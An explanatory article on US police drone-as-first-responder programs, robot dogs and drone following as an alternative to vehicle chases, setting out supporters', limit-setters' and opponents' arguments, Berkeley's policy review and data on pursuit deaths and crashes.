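# Police drones and robots that follow people: pursuit, escalation and accountability

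## Police drones, ground robots and the police chase

A police drone is a small uncrewed aircraft with a camera, flown by an officer on the ground. Police in the United States at first carried drones in patrol cars and launched them at searches, crash sites and sieges. Since 2018, a growing number of departments have instead kept them on rooftops and sent them straight to emergency calls, where they often arrive before any officer. This practice is called drone as first responder, or DFR. A drone that arrives early can also follow anyone who leaves the scene, which gives police an alternative to racing after a suspect or letting the suspect go. Some departments also own ground robots, which they send mostly into places where an armed person may be hiding. Arguments about all of these machines involve how to weigh catching someone against the harm the attempt may cause.

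Drone as first responder (DFR) programs began in Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 277,000 people near the Mexican border. *Chula Vista Police Department’s Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (Hickman and Jenkins, 2024) traces the idea to a police shooting in a neighbouring department in 2016. Afterwards Chula Vista began sending plainclothes officers in unmarked cars to serious calls ahead of the uniformed patrol, to look around and report back. The department later used a drone for this scouting, through a trial that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of US airspace, ran from 2017 to 2020 to fit drones in among other aircraft. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) dates the first DFR flights to October 2018. At first the department flew from one roof, three days a week, and no further than a nautical mile out. By 2021 it had four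 roofs and permission to fly over the whole city.

### One call in five steps

In *Drone as First Responder*, the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), which studies police equipment for the US Department of Justice, divides a DFR flight into five stages: triage, deploy, monitor and inform, return, and document. These stages fit well with a call that Chula Vista's police handled in 2019, when someone reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop.

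Triage is the choice of whether to send a drone. In Chula Vista, an officer at headquarters listens to 911 calls live, sometimes before a dispatcher has assigned them to anyone, and sends a drone if it looks useful. An officer already on the way can also ask for one. The department keeps its DFR drones for the two most urgent classes of call, which include reports of a man with a gun. Other departments also send drones to less urgent calls, such as shoplifting or trespass. Weather and distance can rule out a flight, and a drone on its way to one call can be diverted to a more urgent one.

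Deploying a drone means launching it and flying it to the scene. Chula Vista split this job between two people. A contractor on the roof handled take-off and landing and could take over the controls if, for example, a helicopter came in low. An officer at headquarters steered the drone in between. The FAA counts the person on the roof as the pilot, but the officer, usually called the remote pilot, does most of the flying and all of the talking to colleagues on the street.

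Police are beginning to fly DFR missions without a person on the roof. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first permission to do so at the end of 2024, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. The drone launches from a dock, a weatherproof box that shelters and charges it. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the retired officer who built the programme in Campbell, California, explains that the box opens and the drone takes off and flies a pre-programmed route to the call. Drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, can leave their docks within 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

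The drone reached the taco shop in under a minute and a half, which is typical of Chula Vista. King and colleagues report that drones there took an average of about 97 seconds on calls where they arrived first. That average makes the drones look slightly faster than they are, because it excludes calls where a patrol car arrived first. Over all calls, the average was just under two minutes.

In the next step, monitoring and informing, the remote pilot told the officers on their way that the man was behaving oddly and seemed to be talking to himself. The officers could also watch the video on the computers in their cars. The man then lit a cigarette with the gun, which showed that it was a lighter, so the officers walked up without drawing their weapons and arrested him for possessing narcotics. If he had run, the remote pilot would have followed him with the camera during this step and called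 out his turns over the radio. A Chula Vista sergeant told Hickman and Jenkins that many arrests happen only because the drone arrived quickly and followed the suspect. This is one officer's impression, and the department had not made a formal evaluation of its programme that could confirm it.

A drone returns when the call is over or its battery runs low. Manufacturers advertise flights of roughly 40 to 55 minutes, part of which is spent travelling to and from the scene. This is plenty for most calls, but it sets a hard limit on following someone unless a second drone can take over, an arrangement Chula Vista obtained permission for in 2019. Battery life is still a problem for drones kept in docks. Police in Redmond, Washington, told CJTTEC that they could not quickly swap these drones' batteries, which slowed their response to later calls.

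After the flight, the department files a record of the mission and stores the video as evidence. Chula Vista uses the same cloud service for drone video as for body cameras. Many departments also publish a flight log. The one in Brookhaven, Georgia, lists the flight path, the address and a short summary of each incident.

### Patrol drones, DFR drones and drones that a sensor launches

Police still carry drones in patrol cars, but use them for a different job. An officer takes one out at the scene, spends two or three minutes setting it up, and flies it by hand nearby. Some are small enough to fly through a house before officers go in. In 2021 Chula Vista's officers used theirs about once every two weeks, while the rooftop drones went to between 300 and 500 calls a month. Patrol drones are bad at following anyone with a head start, because the person is usually gone by the time the drone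 is in the air.

A DFR drone waits at a fixed site, and a pilot launches and oversees it from an operations centre. Some departments instead have the drone travel with an officer but still fly it remotely. Asheville, North Carolina, for example, has fitted a dock to the back of an officer's pickup truck, and a pilot in the command centre flies the drone.

A sensor can also launch a drone. When a gunshot detector registers a bang, for instance, its signal sends the nearest drone to the spot with little or no human involvement. The dock and aircraft can be the same as in an ordinary DFR programme. The difference is what starts the flight, so the word "autonomous", which vendors and critics both use freely, needs a more precise definition.

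### Launching, flying, tracking and deciding

Autonomy here means how much the machine does without a person's input. It differs for launching, flying, tracking and deciding, and a department can automate one of these completely while leaving another entirely to its officers.

Flying is the most automated part of police drone work. A remote pilot can type an address or drop a pin on a map, and the drone flies there, steers around obstacles and returns to its dock on its own. A person still supervises the flight. The FAA's standard permission is based on one remote pilot per drone, and a department must apply separately to have one person supervise several. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that 14 agencies had this additional permission in March 2026.

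People still launch most police drones, though Miami Beach shows how this is changing. Police there fly drones from a dock in the city's main entertainment district, and CJTTEC describes a feature they were testing for traffic stops. When an officer asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position. Control software from the drone's maker, Skydio, picks up the signal, and the drone takes off, flies to the officer and streams video without anyone at headquarters steering it. The officer still decides to ask for help, and the software removes only the step between the request and the take-off. Most Miami Beach flights remained manual because the streets are tight and the remote pilots work closely with officers on the ground.

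Software from Aerodome, now part of the police technology firm Flock Safety, is designed to sort incoming 911 calls by whether they warrant a drone and to launch the nearest one itself. Sorting the calls this way would automate triage as well. CJTTEC lists these features without vouching for them.

Tracking means keeping the camera on a moving person or car. The remote pilot can do it by hand, and on some models software can do it once the pilot has marked the target. The software's typical error is a target switch, in which it starts following a similar person or vehicle nearby instead of the right one.

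In the programmes described here, people still decide whether to follow someone, when to stop, whether to send officers in and whether to use force. Automation can influence those decisions. A remote pilot who steers by hand has to keep choosing to follow the person, whereas tracking software continues until somebody intervenes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that is critical of police drones, wrote that drone companies had that year begun selling models that require hardly any human intervention. This is a fair description of what is on sale as far as launching and flying are concerned, and Redmond's police already run most of their flights that way. Miami Beach's police have the feature but seldom use it.

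### How many departments fly them

Drone pilots in the United States ordinarily have to keep the aircraft in sight, which limits a drone launched from a rooftop to a mile or a mile and a half from its base. To fly farther, a police department needs a waiver from the FAA that lets it fly beyond the pilot's sight. Counts of these waivers are the best available numbers on the spread of drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs, but people often misread them.

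In August 2023, King and colleagues knew of at least 16 police departments with active drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes and about 100 more that were considering one, out of nearly 18,000 police agencies in the United States. In April 2025, the FAA introduced a much faster application process for DFR waivers. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), an EFF article based on a list the FAA released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that the FAA granted 976 DFR waivers between 2018 and April 2025. Over 1,000 agencies then received one by February 2026, more than in the previous seven years combined.

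Later counts come from the FAA's public list of the new waivers, which had 952 entries on 21 August 2026, 1,200 on 1 October and 1,600 on 30 November. These figures do not continue the earlier series. The list counts waivers rather than agencies, and the police in Boulder, Colorado, appear on it twice. It must also have been running behind, because the August total is lower than the number of agencies that already held waivers in February. Some of the list's growth since August is probably the FAA catching up on old entries.

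An agency can hold a waiver without running a programme. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes DFR as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". The same document covers a drone on a rooftop dock and a drone that never leaves its pilot's view. Waiver holders include fire departments, a Coast Guard command and a Florida city that obtained one for its utilities department. Some new waivers replace permissions that the FAA issued to police under earlier schemes and no longer renews. Adding 976 to the later figures therefore overstates the number of agencies involved.

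The number of working programmes is much less certain. Writing after the April 2025 change, CJTTEC estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones in some way and that only several dozen had a DFR programme, but said the exact number was unknown. The number has surely risen since. DroneXL reported that Axon, which sells DFR systems, estimated in an early 2026 letter to shareholders that a DFR mission starts somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, or some 2,900 times a day. It would take between 170 and 290 departments as busy as Chula Vista was in 2021 to fly that many. This is a crude calculation from a vendor's estimate, but it suggests a few hundred programmes and not yet thousands.

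### Ground robots

Police have far fewer ground robots than drones, and the ground robots are much slower. The older kind runs on tracks or wheels, and bomb squads have used it for decades to handle suspicious packages. The newer kind is the robot dog, a four-legged machine such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which can climb stairs and open doors. An officer usually steers it from a handheld screen, choosing where it goes and what it does there, while the robot places its feet and keeps its balance automatically. Police use robot dogs mainly in standoffs, to look around a corner or carry a phone to someone who has barricaded a door. Spot moves at about a brisk walking pace, too slow to catch someone who runs, so drones are the machines that matter in a chase.

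### Chasing, following and breaking off

In a chase, officers in vehicles or on foot try to catch someone who knows they are being pursued and is fleeing. Police want an alternative mainly because chases kill bystanders as well as the people who flee. The alternative is remote following, in which officers hang back while a drone, a helicopter or a tag stuck to the car tracks the fleeing person. Breaking off means ending a chase or a remote following before the person is caught.

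Suppose a patrol officer signals the driver of a stolen car to pull over, and the driver speeds away. The officer turns on the siren and chases the car. The driver runs a red light, and a sergeant listening on the radio tells the officer to break off the chase, so the officer turns off the siren and slows down. The police may still be able to follow the car. If a drone is overhead, its remote pilot can watch the car from a few hundred feet up while the patrol cars stay several streets behind. The chase has then become a remote following. The driver parks behind a shop and walks off, and officers make the arrest on foot.

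The drone might instead lose the car in a parking garage. In that case the following has failed, but nobody has broken it off, because breaking off is a decision. If the sergeant calls the drone home, perhaps because the driver is still speeding through traffic and seems to know the drone is there, the police have broken off the following too. A department can also set a stop rule, a written condition that tells officers in advance when they must break off a chase or call back a drone.

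Whether police are following a driver remotely depends on where the officers are. If a patrol car stays close behind the driver with its siren on, it is still a chase, even with a drone overhead. Accounts of drones "assisting" in pursuits often omit whether the cars dropped back, so readers cannot tell whether police chased the driver or followed remotely.

Drones are also limited by speed and range. The model Chula Vista flew in 2021 had a top speed of 51 miles an hour, and the city's waiver confined it to the city and to within three nautical miles of its launch site. King and colleagues still considered helicopters better for long-distance pursuits. A driver going 80 miles an hour on the freeway would outrun such a drone within minutes, leaving police to chase the car, call for a helicopter if there is one, or let the driver go.

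## Three views on machines that follow people

Police chiefs, drone makers, civil liberties lawyers and city councils disagree about whether police should have drones and robots, and on what conditions. Supporters want police to use them widely, because a drone can lead officers to a fleeing person without a chase. Others would allow them only within limits that elected officials set before the first flight. Opponents don't want cities to buy them. Many people's views fall between these, and a law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, took two of the three positions in a single presentation.

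### Use them, because they replace the chase

Blake Resnick, chief executive of the drone maker BRINC, makes the boldest form of this argument. Vehicle chases put many lives at risk, he said, whereas a drone can bring police to "the desired end state without risking any lives", as McNabb reported in *Can Drones Replace High-Speed Police Pursuits?* (2026). Written out as premises, the argument runs:

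1. Police have good reason to catch the people who flee from them.
2. Chasing those people endangers officers, the people who flee and everyone else on the road.
3. A drone can keep a fleeing person in view while officers slow down or drop out, so officers can make the same arrest once the person stops.
4. People flee less dangerously when no patrol car is behind them.
5. The flight does little harm of its own.

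Conclusion: police should follow fleeing people by drone instead of chasing them.

Resnick said that chases are dangerous and that a drone can replace one. His conclusion also depends on an assumption he did not state, that drivers calm down once the patrol cars have gone. A driver who keeps running red lights with only a drone overhead can still kill someone, so "without risking any lives" could be true only if that assumption holds. Even then, some risk probably remains.

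The claim that a drone can replace a chase rests on the idea that officers don't need to match a car's speed and turns if a drone keeps it in sight. Most police drones are limited in speed and battery life, and they could lose their mobile data connection as the suspect moved across a city. BRINC built a model called Guardian to fix all three problems. By the company's figures, it flies for more than an hour at over 60 miles an hour, and it switches to a satellite link where the mobile network fails. The fastest drivers might still get away from it. Resnick also presents Guardian as a replacement for many helicopter flights, since most departments cannot afford a helicopter.

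Police leaders tend to make a broader case. In *Drone as First Responder – and the 3 Questions Every Police Leader Should Ask*, Moulton (2026), the retired chief of El Cajon, California, compares the drone to the police radio, which shortened the time between a department learning something and its officers knowing it. In his account, officers avoid chases because the drone keeps tracking the person while they back off. They avoid force because they already know what to expect, whereas before they would have prepared for the worst reading of the dispatcher's notes.

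Moulton also answers the objection that a drone can see but cannot arrest anyone or step between an attacker and a victim. He replies that avoiding a chase is itself a result, and so is clearing a call without driving to it. This is fair in principle, but his evidence doesn't show that drones prevent chases. Chula Vista's police resolved roughly a quarter of their drone missions without sending an officer, mostly on calls that turned out not to need one, and he gives no count of chases avoided. He is more careful about the drones' limits, and tells chiefs to plan for drones that cover only a certain radius, in flyable weather, during staffed hours.

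Other supporters hardly mention chases. Jennifer Louis, Berkeley's police chief, told residents that drones could ease staff shortages, improve safety and help officers calm encounters. Matt Rabe, a police inspector in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, which started a DFR programme in January 2026, asked how police could otherwise "do more with less". Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, also quotes Keith Kauffman of Flock Safety, who described the attraction as one person running several drones in several places. A city that buys drones for these reasons will also have them available to follow people who run, whether or not its council discussed chases.

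Several of these supporters earn money from the programmes they recommend. BRINC sells Guardian. Kauffman directs DFR strategy for Flock, which had contracts with 85 police departments in early 2026. Moulton advises public safety technology companies. Skydio, whose drones the Miami Beach police fly, also has a large stake in the outcome. In November 2026 Axon, which sells police body cameras and Tasers, invested $1.2 billion in Skydio, valuing it at $5.2 billion before the investment (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). Axon also became the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety customers in the United States and Canada.

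The sales case for Skydio's drones emphasizes speed and information more than chases. When Axon and Skydio first announced their partnership, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said drones would give first responders more time, more information and, in effect, more resources, as Commercial UAV News reported in *Axon and Skydio Partner to Deliver Scalable Drone Offering for Public Safety*. Axon now says that agencies with the Skydio system have cut their response times to priority calls by as much as 65 percent, a figure that Roebuck (2026) repeats in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. That is the best result among Axon's customers, and the typical result can't be inferred from it.

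Critics reject the premise that the flight does little harm of its own. They point out that a drone on its way to a fleeing driver films hundreds of bystanders. Some also doubt that drivers calm down or that the drone keeps track of them. A good trial could settle those doubts in the supporters' favour, but it could not settle whether filming bystanders is a harm that police must justify.

### Allow them only within limits set beforehand

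Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, supports some police robots but worries about many others. In an interview with Bloomberg News about Spot, a robot dog that around 60 American police departments had by December 2025, he said nobody wants police to risk their lives needlessly or enter an emergency without knowing what to expect. He therefore approves of robots in situations that a department has specified in writing in advance. But "the overuse of robotics in policing will further dehumanize police to the public", according to the lab's summary of the interview, *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025). He thinks people's unease around robots is reasonable, and that heavy use would break down the ties with residents on which policing has long depended.

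Privacy rules would not answer this worry, because even a robot that recorded nothing would still be a machine in a place where residents used to meet an officer. Calo was speaking of robot dogs, but the point also applies to drones, and Kauffman's picture of one pilot covering several incidents at once is close to what Calo fears. A department could reply that officers freed by drones from pointless calls will have more time to talk to people, but the department would decide whether they spend it that way.

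Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Karp he fears people will not feel free if there are "constant eyes in the sky" from the moment they leave home and a computer stores a record of everywhere they have walked or driven. He also said that how far police may watch a city should be decided through the democratic process, "not by police departments acting unilaterally". People can accept this second point and still want drones, as long as their council votes on the terms.

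Together these reasons make an argument of the following shape:

1. In some emergencies a drone or robot can spare people serious danger.
2. The same machine can watch people who have done nothing, and too many such machines will cost police the trust of residents.
3. Departments tend to widen the use of a tool once they have it, and their own guidelines do not reliably stop them.
4. Rules that elected officials adopt before the purchase, with an end date and a way to check compliance, can stop them.

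A city should allow these machines only for uses it has written down beforehand, and the permission should lapse unless the results justify renewing it.

Berkeley has produced the most detailed version of such rules. Its police department wanted a drone as first responder (DFR) programme, and the Police Accountability Board, a civilian body that oversees the department, asked the Criminal Law & Justice Center at UC Berkeley's law school to review the plan. In February, Maftah (2026) presented the centre's findings to the board in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, including three stages that the city should complete if it went ahead.

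In the first stage, someone other than the vendor would assess the risks, including whether the flights might violate constitutional rights, and would use San Francisco's flight patterns to predict which neighbourhoods the drones would visit most. The city would also have to publish the programme's full cost over the life of the equipment.

A 12-month pilot would follow, limited to the gravest emergencies (violent crime, fires, and search and rescue), and would end automatically. The city would store all the video itself, and the vendor would have no access to it. Police would log demographic data on their flights, and the city would cap the number of flights over each census tract, a Census Bureau area of a few thousand people.

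In the remaining stage, the council would set the pilot's thresholds for success by ordinance, a binding local law. The thresholds would cover response time, compliance with warrants, the spread of flights across neighbourhoods, and cost compared with alternatives. The centre numbered this stage last, but the council would have to pass the ordinance before the pilot began. Otherwise the department could wait for the results and then choose whichever measure had come out well.

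The February version of these rules excluded property crime, so a drone could not have followed the driver of a stolen car unless the case also involved violence. The list of measures includes how fast the drone arrived but not chases avoided or people hurt in chases, so a city could complete the pilot, meet every threshold, and still not know whether Resnick was right.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board made its own suggestions in a draft letter to the council, included in its *Police Accountability Board Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026). It wanted a short list of permitted emergencies, a supervisor's approval before each flight except in urgent threats to public safety, and deletion of ordinary footage after seven days instead of the 60 the department had proposed. The police had said they wanted drones for tasks such as finding fleeing suspects and tracking vehicles from a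 safe distance. The board reasoned that these tasks need live video but not an archive. Police could still keep any footage with value as evidence.

Opponents do not believe that rules of this kind will hold. Supporters mostly accept some rules. Moulton himself tells chiefs to publish flight logs, consult residents before launch, and name the person who may cancel an officer's response based on drone video. Supporters would more likely object to the scope of the pilot program. If drones may fly only to the most serious emergencies, they will miss many fleeing drivers and most of the calls on which departments hope to save officers' time.

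### Do not buy them

The case for refusal shares much of its material with the case for limits, but treats the lack of evidence as decisive:

1. A city should buy a surveillance tool only if it has good evidence that the benefits outweigh the costs.
2. Nobody has produced that evidence for police drones.
3. The costs to privacy, free assembly, fair treatment and the city's budget are already visible elsewhere.
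4. Written limits will not contain those costs once police have the drones.

Conclusion: the city should not buy them.

A 2021 California law, AB 481, treats police drones as military equipment. A council may approve them only if it determines that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that safeguards protect people's rights. The law also requires public hearings. In cities including San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton, sceptical residents have used the hearings to object to warrantless searches and to the amount of footage that cities keep, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). Police at those hearings have asked to use drones in everyday patrol, not only in emergencies, and opponents can cite these requests as proof that the uses keep growing.

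The Berkeley centre's main recommendation in February, given by Maftah, was that the council reject the police proposal "in its current form". The reasons included a lack of support in other cities' records and in peer-reviewed research for the claims about staffing, safety and calmer encounters. The centre's own comparison of San Francisco's crime categories, which it called descriptive and not causal, showed no benefit from drones in solving cases.

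The centre worried that the flights could violate the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and assembly and forbid unreasonable searches. It cited *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court case on tracking a person's movements over time without a warrant. Following one driver for ten minutes is very different from collecting days of phone location records, as police did in that case. The comparison fits better if a department keeps the video from every flight and can search it later.

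The police department's estimate of $277,000 a year in running costs also left out data storage, mobile connections and replacement aircraft. The department had planned to buy mostly Chinese-made DJI drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made drones on a list that blocks approval of new models. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, but Berkeley could have trouble replacing them.

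The digital rights group EFF gives the most vivid reasons for refusal, although it does not quite call for it. It is concerned about drones that also read licence plates. Flock Safety, which runs a large network of roadside plate readers, can have its drones read plates too, and one of its executives told prospective police customers that the drones "are flying LPR cameras as well", meaning licence plate readers. A drone on its way to any call could then record the position of every car beneath it. EFF argues that plate readers already log the movements of people who will never have anything to do with a crime, that their mistakes lead police to stop the wrong car, and that officers have misused law enforcement databases in hundreds of cases. It adds that some cities may not realise they are approving a plate reader when they approve a drone. Around late 2025, the feature was still off on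 some of Flock's drones, though the police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to switch it on.

EFF also worries about what departments could attach to drones later. Manufacturers and police have discussed adding microphones, weapons, and devices that imitate a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them. These are discussions, not purchases, but they explain why opponents put little weight on what a drone can do when the council approves it.

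Beryl Lipton, an EFF researcher, told Karp that many local rules apply when a department buys equipment with public money, so a donation can bypass them. San Francisco accepted $9.4 million from the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs for the centre from which its police would run their drones. The department responded that it had worked closely with the city attorney and had no concerns. Lipton's point is a particular problem for the Berkeley centre, which had decided that policy language was too weak and wanted the restrictions built into the purchase.

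Even so, EFF asks communities to demand restrictions and keep the technology "under tight control". Its reasons lead some readers to refuse the drones and others, who trust regulation more, to regulate them. Berkeley's accountability board was open to drones but objected strongly to Flock as the supplier, because federal immigration authorities had gained access to data from Flock's cameras elsewhere.

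A council can also reject a proposal without a majority against it. In July 2026 a deadlocked vote stopped a police drone pilot program planned for north Minneapolis, according to *Minneapolis Police Drone Expansion Fails in Deadlocked Council Vote* (2026).

Supporters disagree that the evidence is missing. Moulton thinks cities with mature programmes already have it. He adds that in the 1930s many departments could not afford radio transmitters and coverage was patchy, yet nobody now thinks radio was oversold. The comparison is weaker than it looks because he picked an invention that succeeded. People who want limits accept that the evidence is thin, but they think a city can set one-year limits while it collects more.

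The case for refusal also fails to address chases. The Berkeley presentation considered drones as a way to answer emergency calls and did not discuss fleeing drivers. The alternatives that the centre later praised, such as Denver's practice of sending mental health workers and paramedics to low-risk calls, do not help with a driver who has just sped away. To answer Resnick, an opponent would also have to argue that police can often let such a driver go and make the arrest later, or that it is acceptable to let some of them escape for good.

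### How one centre came to hold two views

In February the centre advised the council to reject the proposal, but it also listed the three stages as conditions in case the council approved it anyway. Lawyers often argue this way, saying for example that there was no contract but that, if there was, their client kept to it. The centre could only advise the council, so it had a reason to describe the least bad form of approval. Rejecting a proposal "in its current form" also leaves the department free to come back with a better one.

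The centre offered fallbacks for the rest of its advice, but it wanted the city to ban drones that can fly indoors whatever else the city decided.

The risk of fallback advice of this kind is that a council inclined to approve can take the conditions and ignore the rejection. But the centre dropped the rejection first, in its full report, which was in the board's packet for March. The report kept the ban on indoor drones and advised the city to authorise outdoor ones as a research pilot, which an independent institution would help to design and evaluate. It kept the three stages but dropped the emergencies-only rule, so the pilot could cover all 13 uses in the police department's draft policy. These include reckless driving, so police might have been able to use a drone to follow a driver who fled dangerously enough.

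The centre's view of the evidence had hardly changed. It found strong support for only one benefit, faster arrival, and still called the promise of these programmes "largely unsubstantiated". In February it had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to say no, but by March it treated it as a reason to run an experiment and suggested that Berkeley could lead the country in producing the missing studies. The centre offered to help find the research partner and the funding, which gave it a modest stake in the pilot.

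The change left a problem with the state law. AB 481 requires the council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, and the centre wrote in March that the council could not yet say so with confidence. The council would presumably have to make the same finding to get drones for a pilot. The risk assessment would come before that vote, but it would examine the costs and dangers. The city would learn about the benefits only after flying the drones for a year.

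### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could go and find out:

- Do drivers slow down when the patrol cars drop back and a drone stays overhead? Supporters need the answer to be yes, at least for most drivers. If drivers who notice the drone keep racing, following them is only a cheaper way to prolong the danger.
- Can the drone keep hold of the right person until officers arrive? Supporters count on the same arrest that a chase would have produced, and a lost car or a target switch would spoil it.
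- Do drones replace chases, or do police use them to follow people whom they would once have let go? A department could make each getaway safer and still end up following many more people.
- Do officers who have seen the scene on video use less force when they get there? Chiefs say so from experience. The Berkeley centre found only single incidents to support it.
- Do written limits hold after a department has the machines? People who want limits and people who want refusal can agree on almost everything else and still part over this.

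The moral disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is about how much danger to bystanders an arrest justifies, and whether that depends on what the person did. Resnick avoids this question by promising an arrest that endangers nobody. But the question still applies if a drone makes a car thief drive any faster than he would have without being followed.

They also disagree about whether watching people who have done nothing wrong harms them if nobody ever misuses the video. Stanley thinks the harm is that people don't feel free, and that deleting the footage afterwards would only partly repair it. Many supporters think a recording that nobody looks at harms no one, and that public flight logs are enough protection.

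The views also differ on who has to prove their case. Opponents want proof of benefit before a city buys anything, while Moulton would let departments start with a useful but patchy tool and improve it. The Berkeley centre moved from one answer to another within a month, on nearly the same evidence, which suggests that conclusions about these machines depend heavily on this choice.

Finally, they disagree about who should decide. A chief can choose most police equipment without asking anyone, but Stanley and the accountability board think residents should have a vote, through their council, on a machine that can follow anyone in the city, even if the council ends up approving it.

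## Does following from the air make a getaway less dangerous?

Supporters of police drones compare them with chases, so the benefit they can claim depends on how much harm chases do and how much of it drones prevent. Chases do a great deal of harm, though nobody counts it completely. Hardly anyone has measured how that harm changes when a drone takes over.

### Who dies in chases

Police chases kill more than one person a day in the United States. *Police pursuit policies should be more restrictive to save lives* (Police Executive Research Forum, 2023) reports 545 deaths in 2020 and 525 in 2021, based on the federal register of fatal road crashes. *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same register and reports 5,425 fatal chase crashes, with 6,352 deaths. Fatal crashes peaked in 2022 at 496. Deaths rose by about 2 percent a year,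 even after adjusting for population growth and the total number of road crashes.

The register misses many deaths. Gollan and Neilson (2024), two reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle, checked it against news stories, court files and police records. It listed 2,342 chase deaths for 2017 to 2021, and they found 662 more. Some were missing because the register excludes crashes that an officer causes on purpose by ramming a car. In 42 cases the police had at first denied that there was a chase, and in 354 the reporters could not tell why the death was missing. They later put the toll for 2017 to 2022 at more than 3,600, or about 600 a year. Neilson said in The Journalist's Resource's *How they did it* that even their database probably undercounted the deaths.

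The register may not label a crash as a chase death if the officer had called off the chase shortly before. If a driver died in a crash a minute after the patrol cars dropped back, while a drone was still following, the death might not be counted as a chase death. Departments that switched from chasing to remote following might then report fewer chase deaths even if just as many people died.

Most people killed in police chases were in the fleeing car, including some passengers who had no say in the decision to flee. From 1996 to 2015, people in the fleeing car made up 65 percent of deaths, bystanders about 30 percent and police officers 1 percent, according to CJTEC's *Vehicle Stoppage and Pursuit Management for Law Enforcement Agencies*, a federally funded guide to police equipment. The Chronicle's first count had a lower share of bystanders, at least 551 of 3,336 deaths, or about 17 percent.

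According to the Chronicle's figures, Black people die in chases at four times the rate of white people, and Latinos at one and a half times the white rate. Black people make up about one in eight US residents but one in four of the bystanders who died. The reporters attribute this largely to location, because deadly chases are much more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods. If drones make getaways safer, those neighbourhoods would benefit most, but they would probably also get most of the flights.

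### How often a chase ends in a crash

Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who has studied police chases since the 1980s, told the Police Executive Research Forum that 30 to 45 percent of them end in a crash. Recent official figures are mostly lower. They come from the Illinois Law Enforcement Training and Standards Board, which collects statewide data, the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 5.05, Emergency Response and Pursuit Driving*, and the New York Police Department, which published a total for 2024. The local news site Streetsblog NYC (2025) also reported the New York department's numbers for the first month of a stricter chase policy.

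| Place and period | Chases | Ended in a crash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2024 | 878 | 142 | 16% |
| San Francisco, 2025 | 156 | 46 | 29% |
| New York, 2024 (crash, damage or injury) | 2,278 | about 570 | about 25% |
| New York, February 2024 | 242 | 50 | 21% |
| New York, February 2025, stricter policy | 37 | 15 | 41% |

Some of this spread must come from how soon officers give up, since a shorter chase has less time to end in a crash. Illinois police caught only 289 of the 878 drivers they chased, so they lost most of the others or let them go. In Connecticut, where a 2019 policy mostly limits chases to violent crimes, officers ended 80 percent of chases early, according to Police1's *Conn. police terminated 80% of pursuits early due to restrictions in 2025* (2026). Most states do not track chases, according to KERA's *Police chases can be deadly* (2025), so nobody can give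 a reliable national share.

A department can also prevent crashes without a drone, by chasing less often. New York's new policy cut chases by 85 percent and crashes by 70 percent. The remaining chases were twice as likely to end in a crash, perhaps because police now chased only the most serious suspects. Jeff Asher's *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits* summarises a fuller study by John Hall and Justin Nix. Between 2022 and early 2025, New York's monthly chases rose from about eight to more than 160, and crashes rose in proportion. The study found no credible evidence that the increase in chases reduced crime, and crime did not rise when the department cut chases back.

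Instead of following a fleeing driver with a drone, police can chase the driver or let them go. Comparing the drone only with a chase credits it with preventing crashes that a stricter pursuit policy would have prevented anyway.

According to San Francisco's report, fleeing drivers caused 45 of the city's 46 chase crashes, and 23 of the 47 people hurt were bystanders. Taking patrol cars out of traffic would therefore directly prevent very few crashes, but it helps if the fleeing driver then slows down.

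Alpert told MPR News' *What the data say about police chases and deadly crashes* (2018) that "more often than not, suspects will slow down once the cops quit chasing." He was describing drivers whom police had stopped chasing altogether. Asher mentions a woman who did not slow down. Police briefly chased her after she shoplifted from a mall, and she drove erratically for several miles before she hit another car and killed two teenagers.

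### What the helicopter study measured

The closest research on following from the air is nearly thirty years old. *Helicopters in Pursuit Operations* (Alpert, 1998) uses a year of police helicopter records from Baltimore, a dense city of narrow streets, and Miami-Dade County, Florida, which is about 25 times as large.

Both departments used similar tactics. When a driver refused to pull over, the patrol cars switched off their lights and sirens and slowed down, unless department policy allowed a chase. If a helicopter was available, its crew radioed the car's position while the officers stayed in the area, far enough back that the driver would not notice them. The officers moved in once the driver had stopped and got out. If no helicopter was available, they usually gave up.

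Police made arrests in 74 of the 89 pursuits that Baltimore's helicopters joined, or 83 percent, and in 39 of 43 in Miami-Dade, or 91 percent. Alpert compared these figures with ground chases, about 75 percent of which ended in an arrest, according to the agencies that reported them. At that rate, police would have made about seven fewer arrests in each place.

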